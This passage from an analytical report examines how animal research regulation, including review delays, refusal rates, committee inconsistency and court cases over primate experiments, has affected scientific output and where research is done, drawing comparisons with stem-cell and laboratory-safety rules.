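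Suppose the mouse team discovers in its second year that it needs to add another operation. The authority takes 40 working days, or 56 calendar days, to approve the amendment, and the team has no other work to do while it waits. The project therefore takes 56 days longer, an increase of 5 percent. The original approval took nearly twice as long as the amendment but added only 20 days to the project.

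Amendments appear to be common in Britain. At the end of 2024 there were 2,315 active project licences, and the Animals in Science Regulation Unit made 905 amendments to project licences that year. At that rate, a five-year project would have about two amendments. In the small Indiana survey, half of the submissions were amendments, 15 percent were new studies, and the rest were reviews of continuing work.

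A team can often keep working while it waits for an amendment to be approved, by analysing data or running another experiment. Minor changes can also go through a simpler process in some places. In Germany, if a change doesn't make things worse for the animals, scientists need only notify the authority and wait two weeks, or less if they hear sooner that there is no objection. Most American institutions let staff or veterinarians deal with small changes. But 20 of the 27 countries that answered the European Commission's question said they evaluate amendments the same way as new projects.

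Some countries go further than the Directive seems to require. The European Commission found in 2017 that a few countries made scientists get approval even for changes that would reduce animals' suffering, which delayed both those changes and the research.

Scientists can avoid some amendments by asking for broad permission at the start. The Directive allows this because a "project" can be anything from one procedure on a few animals to a five-year programme involving thousands. A broad application takes longer to write and evaluate, but it lets the team adjust its methods later. If governments required approval for emulation research, the breadth of the permission could matter more than the length of any single review, since programmers may want to change an emulation every day.

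### How often authorities refuse or question an application

Between 2018 and 2022, authorities in the EU and Norway made about 78,500 decisions and refused 3,725 projects, just under 5 percent. The yearly rate varied between 3.5 and 6.7 percent. Refusals prevented at most one proposed project in twenty, and probably fewer, because some refused applicants will have revised their plans and applied again.

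Refusal rates vary widely between countries. In 2017, Hungary refused 24 percent of applications, Italy 20 percent and Poland 15 percent. These three countries made about a seventh of the decisions and nearly nine-tenths of the refusals. Germany, France and the UK together made more than 8,000 decisions and reported no refusals.

German and French scientists very likely proposed some unacceptable projects, but according to the European Commission, scientists usually revise an application during evaluation and sometimes withdraw it before officials can refuse it. A Polish committee may therefore refuse an application that a German authority would return with a list of questions. This would also help explain how Poland can be both quick and strict.

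In the DFG's survey, officials asked questions about 76 percent of applications. The median application drew 13 questions over two rounds, one in ten drew more than 40, and one drew 119. Scientists typically took 11 working days to answer. Each round lengthens the process, but the number of questions correlated only weakly (0.28) with the time the authorities themselves took. This suggests that much of that time goes on something other than the questions, such as waiting for a free official or the next committee meeting.

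There is no good estimate of how often review changes an experiment in a way that matters to the science or to the animals. Some of the questions raised in review will have led scientists to use fewer animals or better pain relief, while others will have asked for a missing date, and the survey didn't separate the two. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* found very few empirical studies of how animal ethics committees perform, and those came from a small number of research groups. One of the studies used the minutes of Swedish committee meetings to trace what the committees had changed.

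### Would another committee decide differently?

In the best-known test of consistency, researchers in the United States planned to recruit 50 institutional committees, with about 500 members in total, and have each review protocols that another institution's committee had recently judged (grant summary, Grantome). *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) reported results for 150 protocols. The two committees' decisions on the same protocol were statistically unrelated, and in most cases where one committee had disapproved a protocol, the other approved it.

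The committees may still have agreed about most protocols. If two committees each approve 90 percent of protocols and their decisions are unrelated, they will reach the same decision 82 percent of the time, because both usually approve. But a protocol that one refuses has a 90 percent chance of being approved by the other. These percentages are invented, but they show how committees can agree on most protocols even when refusals depend mostly on which committee reviews them.

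The second committees were also judging work from other institutions, so their decisions had no practical effect. They may have been less careful than usual, or more willing to criticise people they would never meet. The study is 25 years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a similar scale.

Later evidence is less direct but points the same way. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* describes earlier research in which committee members had very different ideas of their role and how much authority they had. In Germany, the authorities in some states ask far more questions than those in others. The DFG argues that the difference must come from the authorities' habits, since scientists in those states are unlikely to write much worse applications.

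Some inconsistency comes from how countries organise review. In the European Commission's latest count, 363 bodies evaluated projects, including 93 in Spain and 89 in France. An average French committee would have handled about 33 applications in 2022, which gives its members little chance to build experience. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes how England monitors the same problem in research on people. Several ethics committees review the same project, and analysts compare the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe propose a score based on how many of the issues raised belong to a set of main themes. A similar exercise for animal research would show whether Plous and Herzog's result still holds.

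Inconsistent review can cause delay even when refusals are rare. Scientists who can't predict what a committee will object to may write longer applications to address every possible objection, or wait to see what other projects get approved before choosing a design.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

A low refusal rate could mean that review is weak. American procedure makes approval easier than refusal, because only the full committee can turn a protocol down. Johnson, Brown and Hickman point out in *Is 'duplicative' really duplication?* that even the chair can't reject one alone. Plous and Herzog also reported that reviewers found serious faults in 61 percent of the protocols, which were hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. If serious faults are as common in European applications, authorities there refuse only a small fraction of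 the faulty ones. But a committee can respond to a confusing application by asking for a clearer one, so these faults don't prove that it approves bad experiments.

Another explanation is that applications are good by the time anyone decides on them. Colleagues, veterinarians and animal-welfare bodies may have suggested improvements before submission, and officials' questions lead to more. Review would then affect research a great deal, but through waiting time and extra work instead of refusals. The German figures fit this explanation better than they fit weak review, since an authority that approves everything without much thought has no reason to ask 13 questions.

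A low refusal rate could also mean that scientists don't submit studies they expect to be refused. Someone who thinks a monkey experiment has no chance may propose a mouse experiment instead, and officials will record one approval. Stricter rules could lower the refusal rate if they deter the weakest proposals. The court cases that have stopped some primate studies could also deter scientists who weren't involved in them. Refusal rates therefore don't measure how much research the rules prevent. Evidence of that loss would have to come from what scientists go on to publish, or from the species and countries they choose.

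## Did the rules reduce scientific output?

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of animal research rules on scientific output by comparing regulated research with similar research the rules didn't cover. Some scientists are sure the rules reduced output. In an opinion piece, *How regulation hamstrings animal research*, Hellekant calls the American committees a larger threat to progress in the health sciences than animal rights activists. Economists have made such comparisons for other rules that affect laboratories, and found losses ranging from almost none to more than half of a field's expected output for a few years.

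### The missing comparison

A rule may reduce scientific output even if output rises after it takes effect. Suppose a country's animal laboratories publish 1,000 papers a year before a new rule and 1,050 a year after it, while similar laboratories without the rule grow from 1,000 papers to 1,100. If the regulated laboratories would otherwise have grown as much, the rule reduced their output by 50 papers a year, or about 5 percent. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because they subtract the change in one group from the change in the other.

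*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) gives three conditions for using the method to study science policy. The two groups should have followed similar trends before the rule, and the rule should not affect the comparison group. The rule should also be unexpected, because scientists who expect it may change their plans before it starts.

The Directive is a poor fit on all three counts. EU governments negotiated it in public for years, then had to apply it from the same date in 2013. Most of them already required some kind of authorisation, which meant that many laboratories saw no sharp change. Projects approved before 2013 could continue under the old rules until as late as 2018, and many of the new cage standards became compulsory only in 2017.

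A comparison group is also hard to find. Laboratories outside Europe depend on different funders, and a change in a national research budget could easily hide the effect of a welfare rule. Laboratories in the same country that don't use animals have the same funders, but some scientists may leave animal research to join them. Each move would lower output in one group and raise it in the other, making the rule look more harmful than it was. The main United States laws, from 1966 and 1985, took effect nationally, so they don't offer an obvious comparison either.

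The effect may also be too small to detect. Surveys of working time suggest animal rules take between 1 and 7 percent of the time lead scientists spend on federal projects, and waiting for approval probably lengthens a long project by only a few percent if the team has other work to do. Output varies by more than that from year to year for many other reasons.

*Effects of the Directive 2010/63/EU on Research on Wild-Sourced Animals*, by Carrilho, von Merten and colleagues, is the closest thing to a before-and-after study of the Directive, but it covers what scientists report in their papers. It reviewed 142 papers on three species of wild mice that scientists in the EU had kept in captivity. Papers published from 2013 onwards were more likely to mention permits, but how often they described the animals' care or the method of killing did not change significantly.

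The same data give a rough count of output. Carrilho and colleagues found 64 papers from January 2000 to August 2010 and 58 from 2013 to 2022, or about six a year in both periods. The Directive may have had no effect, or it may have stopped the field from growing as fast as the rest of biology. It may also have made no difference to a field that was already losing popularity. We can't tell which explanation is right without a comparison group.

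### What scientists told interviewers

Interviews can show how scientists think a rule affected them, but not how much research was lost. ANIMPACT, an EU-funded project that ran from 2013 to 2016, interviewed 26 laboratory scientists in Denmark, Portugal and the UK. Most of the scientists worked with mice. Their average age was 50, so many of them had also worked under the earlier rules.

According to ANIMPACT's *Final Publishable Summary Report*, these scientists generally accepted that animal research needed regulation but complained about long waits, inflexible licences and unnecessary paperwork. Few noticed much change from the Directive itself, as one would expect if national rules were already strict. This suggests that a study of the Directive would miss most of the effect of regulation as a whole.

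One Danish scientist blamed slow approval for falling behind competitors: "I can wait for a year then everybody [else] is publishing". The scientist had never heard collaborators in other countries complain of a similar wait. A year is much longer than the Directive's deadline, but the scientist may have been including time spent preparing the application and answering questions.

If the scientist was right, the laboratory lost a publication and perhaps its next grant because of the wait. Science lost much less, because somebody else published the result. The loss to science would be larger if every laboratory had to wait a year, or if the Danish team had an idea nobody else was pursuing. Adding up complaints from individual scientists is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the total loss of knowledge.

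ANIMPACT's interviewees also said that scientists had dropped some experiments because they would have needed too many animals. This is direct evidence of lost output, though the interviews don't show how many experiments were lost or whether they would have been any good. One scientist described having to use an old method of anaesthesia for the rest of a five-year licence, even if a better one became available. In that case, a rule meant to protect animals could harm both the animals and the research.

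The interviews probably miss the scientists who suffered most, because anyone who had given up animal research because of the rules, or never started, was unlikely to be in the sample. On the other hand, people who dislike paperwork may blame it for delays that had other causes.

### Laboratory safety at the University of California

A fatal accident let economists measure the effect of a different kind of rule. In December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring a highly flammable chemical when it caught fire. She died 18 days later. Investigators found that she had not been adequately trained, and prosecutors later brought criminal charges against the university and the professor who ran the laboratory.

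UCLA tightened its safety rules within months. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, and inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to 4,500 in 2012. A 2012 legal settlement required the University of California's other campuses to adopt stricter practices too.

*Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) followed 592 of the university's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017. It compared 512 "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals or biological materials, with 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computation and had little reason to change. The two groups followed similar trends before the accident.

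After the accident, the wet laboratories published 0.28 fewer papers a year than the comparison predicted, a fall of about 3 percent, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Output dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015, then recovered, which could mean laboratories took a few years to develop efficient routines. Galasso and colleagues compare the result with earlier research that found the unexpected loss of laboratory equipment reduced publications by about 15 percent.

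The study is good evidence against a large loss, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Even with hundreds of laboratories and a clear starting date, Galasso and colleagues couldn't tell whether a 3 percent fall was real, and a fall of that size is within the range that the time surveys suggest for animal rules. They also had no data on each laboratory's funding. If wet laboratories received more money after 2008, the increase could have hidden some of the loss, although national surveys suggest that funding grew faster for computer science than for chemistry.

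The rules had a clearer effect on what some laboratories studied. Among 42 wet laboratories at UCLA, Galasso and colleagues identified the eight that had used dangerous chemicals most heavily. Compared with the others, these eight later published about 1.2 fewer papers a year involving dangerous chemicals, mostly because they used fewer flammable ones. Their total output didn't fall significantly. They also became less willing to try dangerous chemicals new to UCLA. Eight laboratories is a small sample, but the result shows that a rule can change research without reducing the number of papers.

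Galasso and colleagues measured the combined effect of the accident and the rules. What happened to their colleague frightened many professors, and some would have been more careful even without new rules. The rules were also mostly training, inspections and written procedures. Scientists did not have to wait for a committee to approve each project, so the study is better evidence of how compliance affects output than of how delay does.

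### Limits on stem-cell funding

American limits on stem-cell research did much more damage, at least at first. In 1998, scientists in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Getting them meant destroying human embryos, which many people thought was wrong. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines if they kept that work separate from their federally funded research, which often meant building a second laboratory.

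Furman and colleagues measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important early studies of these cells. For comparison, they counted papers that cited 51 early studies of RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was also a new discovery in the late 1990s and just as exciting, but the policy didn't affect it. They then checked whether American scientists had fallen further behind foreign scientists in stem cell research than in RNA interference.

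The rules reduced American scientific output to about 35 to 40 percent below the expected level overall. The gap was largest in 2002 and 2003, at nearly 59 percent, and averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

If the average shortfall applied in each of the seven years from 2001 to 2007, it would total two and a half to three years of expected American output. Laboratories in other countries kept working and Americans could build on their results, so this shortfall doesn't mean that the policy delayed stem-cell science by three years.

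The policy may not have caused the whole loss. Output had already fallen by about half in 2001, even though the announcement came in August and a paper typically takes at least six months to produce. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists were reacting to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grant applications on hold. If so, uncertainty about the policy did as much harm as the policy did.

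Scientists with more money and better connections coped best. Output from the top 25 American universities fell by about a third but recovered almost completely after 2003. Output from other American institutions fell by 46 percent and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no loss after that.

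Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that the United States had about the same share of them as it had in related fields. Countries with stricter policies, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, did much worse:

| Share of papers, 1999–2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference (1998–2010) |
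|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with strict limits | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both fit a sharp early loss followed by a recovery, helped by money from private donors and states such as California. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on these cells from the first five years after their discovery, so the years when Furman and colleagues saw the worst losses barely affect the total. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag in the United States, and they describe separate research in which American work on creating new cell lines, the activity the policy targeted, declined.

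Vakili and colleagues' comparison with other stem cells may exaggerate the harm from strict national limits. A German scientist who couldn't easily work on human embryonic cells could switch to adult or mouse cells, which would lower Germany's share of one field and raise its share of the other. But the strict countries' share of human embryonic cell research was also far lower than their share of RNA interference research, where such switching was unlikely. Some of these countries may also have had less interest in embryonic cells, since the moral views that led to the limits could have discouraged scientists directly.

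### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

The evidence is harder to interpret for American rules on dangerous pathogens, which are sometimes cited as another example of regulation that damaged research. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the rules to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a fake letterhead to order plague bacteria from a supplier. Congress responded with controls on shipping dangerous organisms. After anthrax sent through the post killed five people in 2001, new laws also required laboratories to register, restrict access and submit staff to security checks. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people were registered.

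Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws. They found that the numbers of papers and of scientists entering the field both rose after 2002. According to CMU Portugal's 2010 announcement of the results, American scientists did not leave en masse, and collaboration within the country didn't suffer. But each paper took two to five times as much funding as before.

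The rules probably explain some of that increase, because secure laboratories and staff checks are expensive. The anthrax attacks also led the government to spend far more on defence against biological weapons. Suppose funding for a field grows fivefold but the number of papers only doubles, because it takes years to train people and build laboratories. Each paper will then cost two and a half times as much, even if no rule has changed. These figures are invented, but the sudden increase in funding could have caused most of the actual rise in cost in the same way.

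Dias and colleagues compared some of their results with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules didn't cover. Scientists began moving in and out of anthrax and Ebola research more quickly after the laws, but there was no such change among *Klebsiella* researchers. That makes it more likely that the rules disrupted careers. The comparison is not much help in judging the rules' effect on the cost of each paper, because *Klebsiella* was not at the centre of the new spending on bioterrorism.

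### Why some rules cost more than others

The University of California's safety rules added work for chemists, but those who took the training and wrote down their procedures could usually run the same experiments as before. The stem-cell policy was harder to adapt to because it restricted an essential material. Scientists who depended on federal grants could not use new cell lines, and most of the old ones were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for medicine.

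How much a rule hinders research also depends on whether scientists can find a way around it. Harvard could raise money and build separate laboratories, but many smaller universities could not. In countries where the law itself restricted stem-cell research, private money helped less. The chemists who relied most on flammable materials could use other chemicals and publish about as much as before, but they had to change their research.

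Most animal research is probably closer to the California case. Authorities approve about 95 percent of applications, and scientists who get permission can usually do something close to the experiment they planned. Primate research may be closer to the stem-cell case, since scientists often can't answer the same question with another species, and some projects have been stopped altogether. The average effect on output across all animal research could therefore be close to zero even if output fell a great deal in a few fields.

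The main reason to expect animal rules to reduce scientific output more than the California safety rules is that animal researchers need approval before each project. Uncertainty is another reason. If stem-cell scientists held back in 2001 because they didn't know what the government would allow, animal researchers may also hold back when they can't predict what a committee will accept. Neither comparison study measured the effect of repeatedly applying for permission, so its size is unknown.

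In both cases, output also recovered over several years as laboratories learned the new procedures or found other funding. Animal research rules are decades old, so scientists have probably adapted to most of them already. A new rule in a field with no experience of review could reduce output more in its first few years than the present animal rules do.

### Do welfare rules pay for themselves?

Many supporters of animal welfare rules argue that the rules improve science. A frightened or sick mouse may give misleading results, and a committee may catch a badly designed experiment before anyone wastes money on it. If so, the rules could increase useful output even though they take up scientists' time.

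Galasso and colleagues use a simple model in which a scientist divides effort between research, *r*, and safety, *s*. The best amount of research effort is *r* = 1 − ρ*s*, where ρ measures how much safety work interferes with research. More safety work reduces research if ρ is positive, but if ρ is negative, safety work makes research easier and more of either leads to more of the other. They found no significant change in output, which fits a ρ close to zero. This could mean that safety work has little effect on research or that it helps and hinders research about equally. The same reasoning applies if *s* is effort spent on animal welfare.

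The European Commission's 2008 impact assessment estimated that the Directive would bring benefits worth about €90 million a year, less than the €143.7 million that officials expected the new requirements to cost. If the whole benefit came from better science, it would equal about 3 percent of the €2.9 billion that European establishments spent on animal research each year. A gain of that size is plausible, but it was an assumption about a law that didn't exist yet, and it would be hard to measure for the same reason that a 3 percent loss is.

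Some evidence suggests that better care improves data. One Danish scientist told ANIMPACT that a mouse in pain or under stress would perform badly in tests of attention and distort the results. Several others said that planning for review had made their experiments better. But some said that welfare measures could confound a study, for example when a painkiller affects the disease they are studying.

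In *Cage enrichment and mouse behaviour* (2004), Wolfer and colleagues tested mice in several laboratories and found that more varied cages, with nesting material and places to climb, did not make behaviour more variable or increase the risk of conflicting results. This answers a common objection from scientists who feared that such cages would make the animals less alike and the results less reliable. The study shows that laboratories can improve housing without losing precision, but it doesn't show that better housing improves precision, which it would have to do to recover its cost through smaller or more reliable experiments.

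Reducing the number of animals can help or harm the science. If a study uses more mice than it needs, a committee that asks for fewer saves money and lives. But if the study is already small, cutting it further makes it more likely to miss a real effect, and the remaining animals may suffer without producing a useful result. Scientists, drug companies and funders told ANIMPACT they worried about using too few animals. One British scientist described using eight animals instead of the calculated five or six, in case something went wrong.

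The best reason to doubt that review improves research design comes from Switzerland, where authorities also carry out harm-benefit analysis. In *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence of Scientific Rigor* (2016), Vogt and colleagues checked 1,277 applications for seven basic protections against biased results, such as assigning animals to groups at random, hiding the groups from the people who measure the results, and calculating how many animals the study needs. Depending on the protection, between 2.4 and 19 percent of applications described it.

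Scientists may have used some of these methods without mentioning them in the application. However, Vogt and colleagues also found that none of 50 papers from the experiments described a calculation of how many animals were needed. At the least, the authorities were judging the benefit of experiments without much of the information they needed to tell whether the results would be reliable. Swiss review may still have improved the animals' care, but as it existed, it was unlikely to prevent enough badly designed studies to justify the burden it put on research.

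## Did research move to other species or other countries?

Welfare rules have moved some research to other species, but there is little evidence that they have sent much of it abroad. The effects are clearest in research with apes and monkeys, but even there, high costs, protests and better alternatives were pushing scientists in the same direction.

### How scientists say they choose a species

ANIMPACT, the EU-funded project that interviewed scientists about the Directive, also sent a questionnaire on the choice of species to nearly 500 researchers in ten countries. Only 76 replied. They rated scientific suitability as by far the most important factor, followed by ethics and then the Directive. Public opinion hardly mattered. Most knew of another species or an animal-free method they could have used, but thought their present animal best suited their question.

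The survey probably understates the influence of rules. ANIMPACT found most of the researchers by searching for published animal studies, so it would have missed anyone who had already switched to cell cultures. Rules and public opinion can also affect researchers indirectly, through funders. Of those who answered, 43 percent thought that public concern about both animal welfare and human health influenced funding bodies, and another 19 percent thought that concern about animal welfare alone did.

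Researchers also switch species for reasons unrelated to welfare law. Between 2005 and 2011, European laboratories used more mice and fewer rats, although EU law protected both equally. The higher cost of housing rats may partly explain this. National statistics can also be misleading. Birds made up 48 percent of the animals that the Czech Republic reported in 2011, because Czech law counts wild birds ringed for research. Showing that a rule changed the choice of species therefore requires looking at particular cases and checking for other causes.

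### Great apes

The EU's ban on great-ape research had almost no immediate effect, because no such research was being done there. *EU Proposal Would Spare Great Apes From Medical Research* (Bai, 2008) reports that Austria, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden already had bans when the Commission proposed one for the whole EU. According to a European Parliament summary of the official statistics, no EU country had reported using apes since 1999.

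The European Commission considered paying for a European breeding colony of apes, in case a new disease made research on them necessary. It rejected the idea partly because the United States and other countries already kept colonies. Because those countries were paying for the colonies, Europe could give up research on apes at little cost and still have the option of resuming it.

The United States then gave up the option as well. Weir's *NIH stops chimp breeding* reported that NIH stopped breeding its chimpanzees in 1995 and later made the decision permanent, citing the cost of lifetime care. By 2011, only 53 of more than 94,000 active NIH projects used chimpanzees, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011). NIH had requested that study after a public dispute over its plan to move chimpanzees to a working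 laboratory from a site in New Mexico where nobody could do invasive research on them.

The study's expert committee concluded that most current biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It recommended that NIH fund such research only if no other model would work, nobody could ethically do the research on people, and going without it would significantly slow or prevent an important advance against a serious disease.

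NIH refused new applications for chimpanzee research while it worked out a policy. In 2013 it decided to retire about 300 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 for future research (National Geographic, 2013). Two years later the US government listed captive chimpanzees as endangered. According to the Jane Goodall Institute's *NIH Announces End to Chimpanzee Research Program*, the listing allowed invasive research only if it would benefit wild chimpanzees. NIH then announced that it would retire the last 50. From May 2016 it limited new grants to noninvasive work such as observation (Dev, *NIH Issues Notice on Research Involving Chimpanzees*).

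These decisions brought the end of American chimpanzee research forward by about 20 years, but cost had already made that end likely. Because breeding had stopped, the federally funded research population was expected to have largely died out by 2037. The committee also found that genetically modified mice, cell-based methods and other models were reducing the need for chimpanzees.

### What the loss of chimpanzees meant for a hepatitis C vaccine

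The most likely serious loss is a vaccine against hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver. The virus infects only humans and chimpanzees. Of the 110 chimpanzee projects that NIH funded between 2001 and 2010, 44 were on hepatitis. The Institute of Medicine's committee split evenly on whether chimpanzees were necessary to develop a preventive vaccine.

There is still no hepatitis C vaccine. *Hepatitis C Virus Vaccine Research* (Hartlage and Kapoor, 2021) calls the lack of a suitable animal a major barrier. Mice engineered to carry the virus need a suppressed immune system, which makes them a poor test of a vaccine. But scientists identified the virus in 1989 and worked on the problem for more than 20 years while chimpanzees were still available.

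Success in chimpanzees was also a weak guide to success in people. In one test, four of five vaccinated chimpanzees cleared the virus, but a similar vaccine did not prevent chronic infection in a later trial of 548 people at high risk of infection. The chimpanzee result may have been partly luck. Chimpanzees clear the virus without help more often than people do. If half of unvaccinated chimpanzees cleared it, at least four in a group of five would do so 19 percent of the time. The one-half rate is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a test on five animals is weak evidence. The 13 chimpanzee tests that Hartlage and Kapoor list used only 57 animals in total.

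Another vaccine protected chimpanzees against the strain it was based on and produced promising immune responses in human volunteers. As of 2021, nobody had run the next trial, which would have tested whether it prevented infection in people. That trial didn't need chimpanzees, so something else delayed the vaccine. Drugs that cure more than 95 percent of treated infections may have made a vaccine seem less urgent, and the virus varies so much that it is hard to vaccinate against.

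Hepatitis C researchers have partly replaced the chimpanzee with the rat. In 2014, scientists discovered a related virus in wild rats in New York, where it causes a similar chronic infection. In 2021, Hartlage and Kapoor noted that only one strain was available and that there was no laboratory test for antibodies that block the virus. *In vivo and in vitro recombinant systems of a novel variant* (2025) added a second strain, and *Development of a Norway rat hepacivirus reporter for high-throughput quantification* (2026) describes a faster way to measure those antibodies. The substitute took more than a decade to develop, and vaccines tested in it still target the rat virus rather than hepatitis C. Other groups are still working on a better mouse model, as in *Assessment of hepatitis C virus permissiveness in iteratively genetically humanized mice* (2025).

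Ending chimpanzee research probably didn't stop a vaccine that was about to succeed, but it may have removed a useful test. A count of affected projects can be a poor measure of the harm, because even a small chance of delaying a vaccine could matter. Hepatitis C kills more than 250,000 people a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing chimpanzees had a 5 percent chance of delaying by five years a vaccine that would prevent 100,000 deaths a year. The expected loss would be 25,000 lives, from a rule that affected about one NIH project in 1,800.

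A scientist quoted by IFLScience said that the United States was the only place where researchers could run controlled tests of vaccines meant for wild chimpanzees. The scientist also predicted that falling NIH support would change where research was done.

Governments banned or restricted ape research when few scientists still depended on it. These bans did little damage, but that is weak evidence about the effect of banning a method that many scientists want to use. The American limits on stem-cell funding came only three years after scientists first isolated the cells, and they did far more damage.

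### Monkeys in brain research

Monkeys are harder to replace in brain research because their vision, hand control and attention resemble ours much more closely than a mouse's do. Monkey research is therefore a better test of what happens when a rule restricts something scientists still want.

In 2009, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court stopped two monkey projects at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. The University of Zurich's *What do the Courts say?* describes one case. The canton's veterinary office approved the experiment in October 2006, but its advisory commission on animal experiments appealed. The health department revoked the permit four months later, and the scientists lost two further appeals. The process took three years.

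The court held that research freedom and animal welfare were equally important, and that officials should count only the knowledge expected from the particular experiment. Basic research can find this test hard to pass. If a treatment depends on five experiments, none of which is useful without the others, officials judging each one alone might see no medical benefit, even though the five together could justify a good deal of harm. Scientific American's *Swiss Primate Legislation Could End Some Brain Research* reports that, before the final ruling, some scientists feared a lower court had in effect banned basic research on primates by asking for benefits within the term of a three-year licence.

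That did not happen. The University of Zurich's *Research Involving Primates* says that the ruling left each later application to be judged separately. In 2012 the university helped found a national centre for primate research, and it now keeps macaques, the monkeys most often used in brain research, for behavioural experiments. Swiss scientists used 190 primates in 2020, mostly in procedures that caused little or no stress. In 2022 a Zurich court stopped an experiment on zebra finches for similar reasons, but according to Johns Hopkins University's *Professional Perspectives*, it was the first such ruling in Switzerland since 2009. Such rulings are too rare to explain a general move away from monkeys.

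The dispute in Bremen lasted much longer. Andreas Kreiter, a neuroscientist at the city's university, has recorded from electrodes in the brains of macaques there since the late 1990s. In 2007 the parties governing Bremen proposed phasing out invasive monkey experiments, according to a 2010 judgment by the local administrative court, Verwaltungsgericht Bremen. The health authority refused Kreiter a new permit in 2008.

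Kreiter sued, and courts repeatedly let him continue while the case went on. An appeal court ruled in his favour in 2012, and in January 2014 Germany's highest administrative court rejected a challenge to that ruling, according to DRZE's *Basic research on primates in Bremen*. The conflict later resumed over new permits. The University of Bremen reported that in one case the court found the authority had "knowingly and unlawfully delayed" its decision.

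The authority refused permission again in November 2023. The court granted it provisionally in April 2024 (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, *Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen hat überwiegend Erfolg*, 2024) and again in March 2026 (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen*, 2026). Both orders allowed only noninvasive work on new animals. The method requires surgery to insert electrodes, so the laboratory could keep working with monkeys that already had implants but couldn't replace them. By March 2026 the dispute had produced at least nine court decisions, according to the list in Verwaltungsgericht Bremen's full order.

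*Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung* (Schirrmeister, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that monkey research at the university, which has 16 macaques, will stop when Kreiter's professorship ends. The city had tried for 18 years to stop his experiments but failed, as he was willing to keep suing. A younger scientist choosing where to work, or whether to work with monkeys at all, might reasonably avoid such a fight.

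### Did the work go abroad?

The best-known scientist to leave Europe is Nikos Logothetis, who studied monkey brains at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. In 2014, German television broadcast undercover footage from his laboratory, and protests and threats followed. The next year he said he would switch from monkeys to rodents. Prosecutors accused him of keeping sick monkeys alive too long, but a court dropped the case before trial. In 2020 he announced he was moving to a new primate research centre in Shanghai.

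The Directive played at most a small part in Logothetis's departure. He had permission for his experiments, and his troubles came mainly from protest, prosecution and a dispute with his employer over how well it had supported him. China, which was investing heavily in primate research, also offered a large new centre. His case shows that a prominent scientist can change both species and country, but we can't infer from one departure how often welfare rules cause such moves.

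Primate use in EU laboratories fell before the Directive applied in 2013. The laboratories used 10,451 primates in 2005, about the same as in 1999, according to GreenFacts. The European Commission reports almost 10,000 in 2008 and about 6,000 in 2011, a fall of roughly 40 percent in three years. Some laboratories may have changed their plans early, since the Commission had published its proposal in 2008. But the totals combine drug testing with basic research, so a few companies could have caused much of the fall by testing fewer drugs or testing them elsewhere.

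Some scientists had expected the law to do far more damage. In March 2009 Roger Lemon, a neuroscientist who studied hand control in monkeys, warned that the draft would halt most basic primate research, including his own (Dolgin, *EU animal research under fire*). Lawmakers later changed the draft, perhaps partly because of warnings like his, and the final Directive allows basic research on monkeys if scientists can show that no other species would do. It would therefore be unfair to count Lemon's forecast as a failed prediction, but it is also a poor basis for estimating how much damage the final law did.

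A possible shortage of monkeys was another reason to expect research to move. The Commission wanted laboratories to stop using macaques with wild-caught parents. It estimated that this could reduce supply by about 10 percent during the transition and push some work to the United States or China. To limit these effects, it proposed delaying the rule for macaques by seven years. It also expected breeders to sell the macaques with wild-caught parents to other countries, in which case the rule would have moved research without sparing many monkeys.

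Companies also send animal studies abroad for other reasons. In the questionnaire behind the Commission's 2008 assessment, respondents attributed outsourcing more to lower wages and specialist skills than to strict welfare law. About half of the experts who later commented on that part of the assessment agreed, and a quarter disagreed. These are opinions, and the Commission had a reason to play down the risk, but the explanation is plausible because compliance is a small part of the cost of most studies.

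Common standards can also reduce the incentive to move. One British funder told ANIMPACT that EU-wide law would make it more comfortable paying for research in other countries. *Locating the 'culture wars' in laboratory animal research* (Davies, 2021) describes how governments compare one another's rules in search of a competitive advantage, while accreditation spreads American standards abroad. A company that leaves Europe may still have to satisfy funders, partners or accreditors who expect similar care. The pressure to leave is probably strongest where a country bans an experiment, because researchers cannot do it there even if they accept extra paperwork.

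### Octopuses and squid

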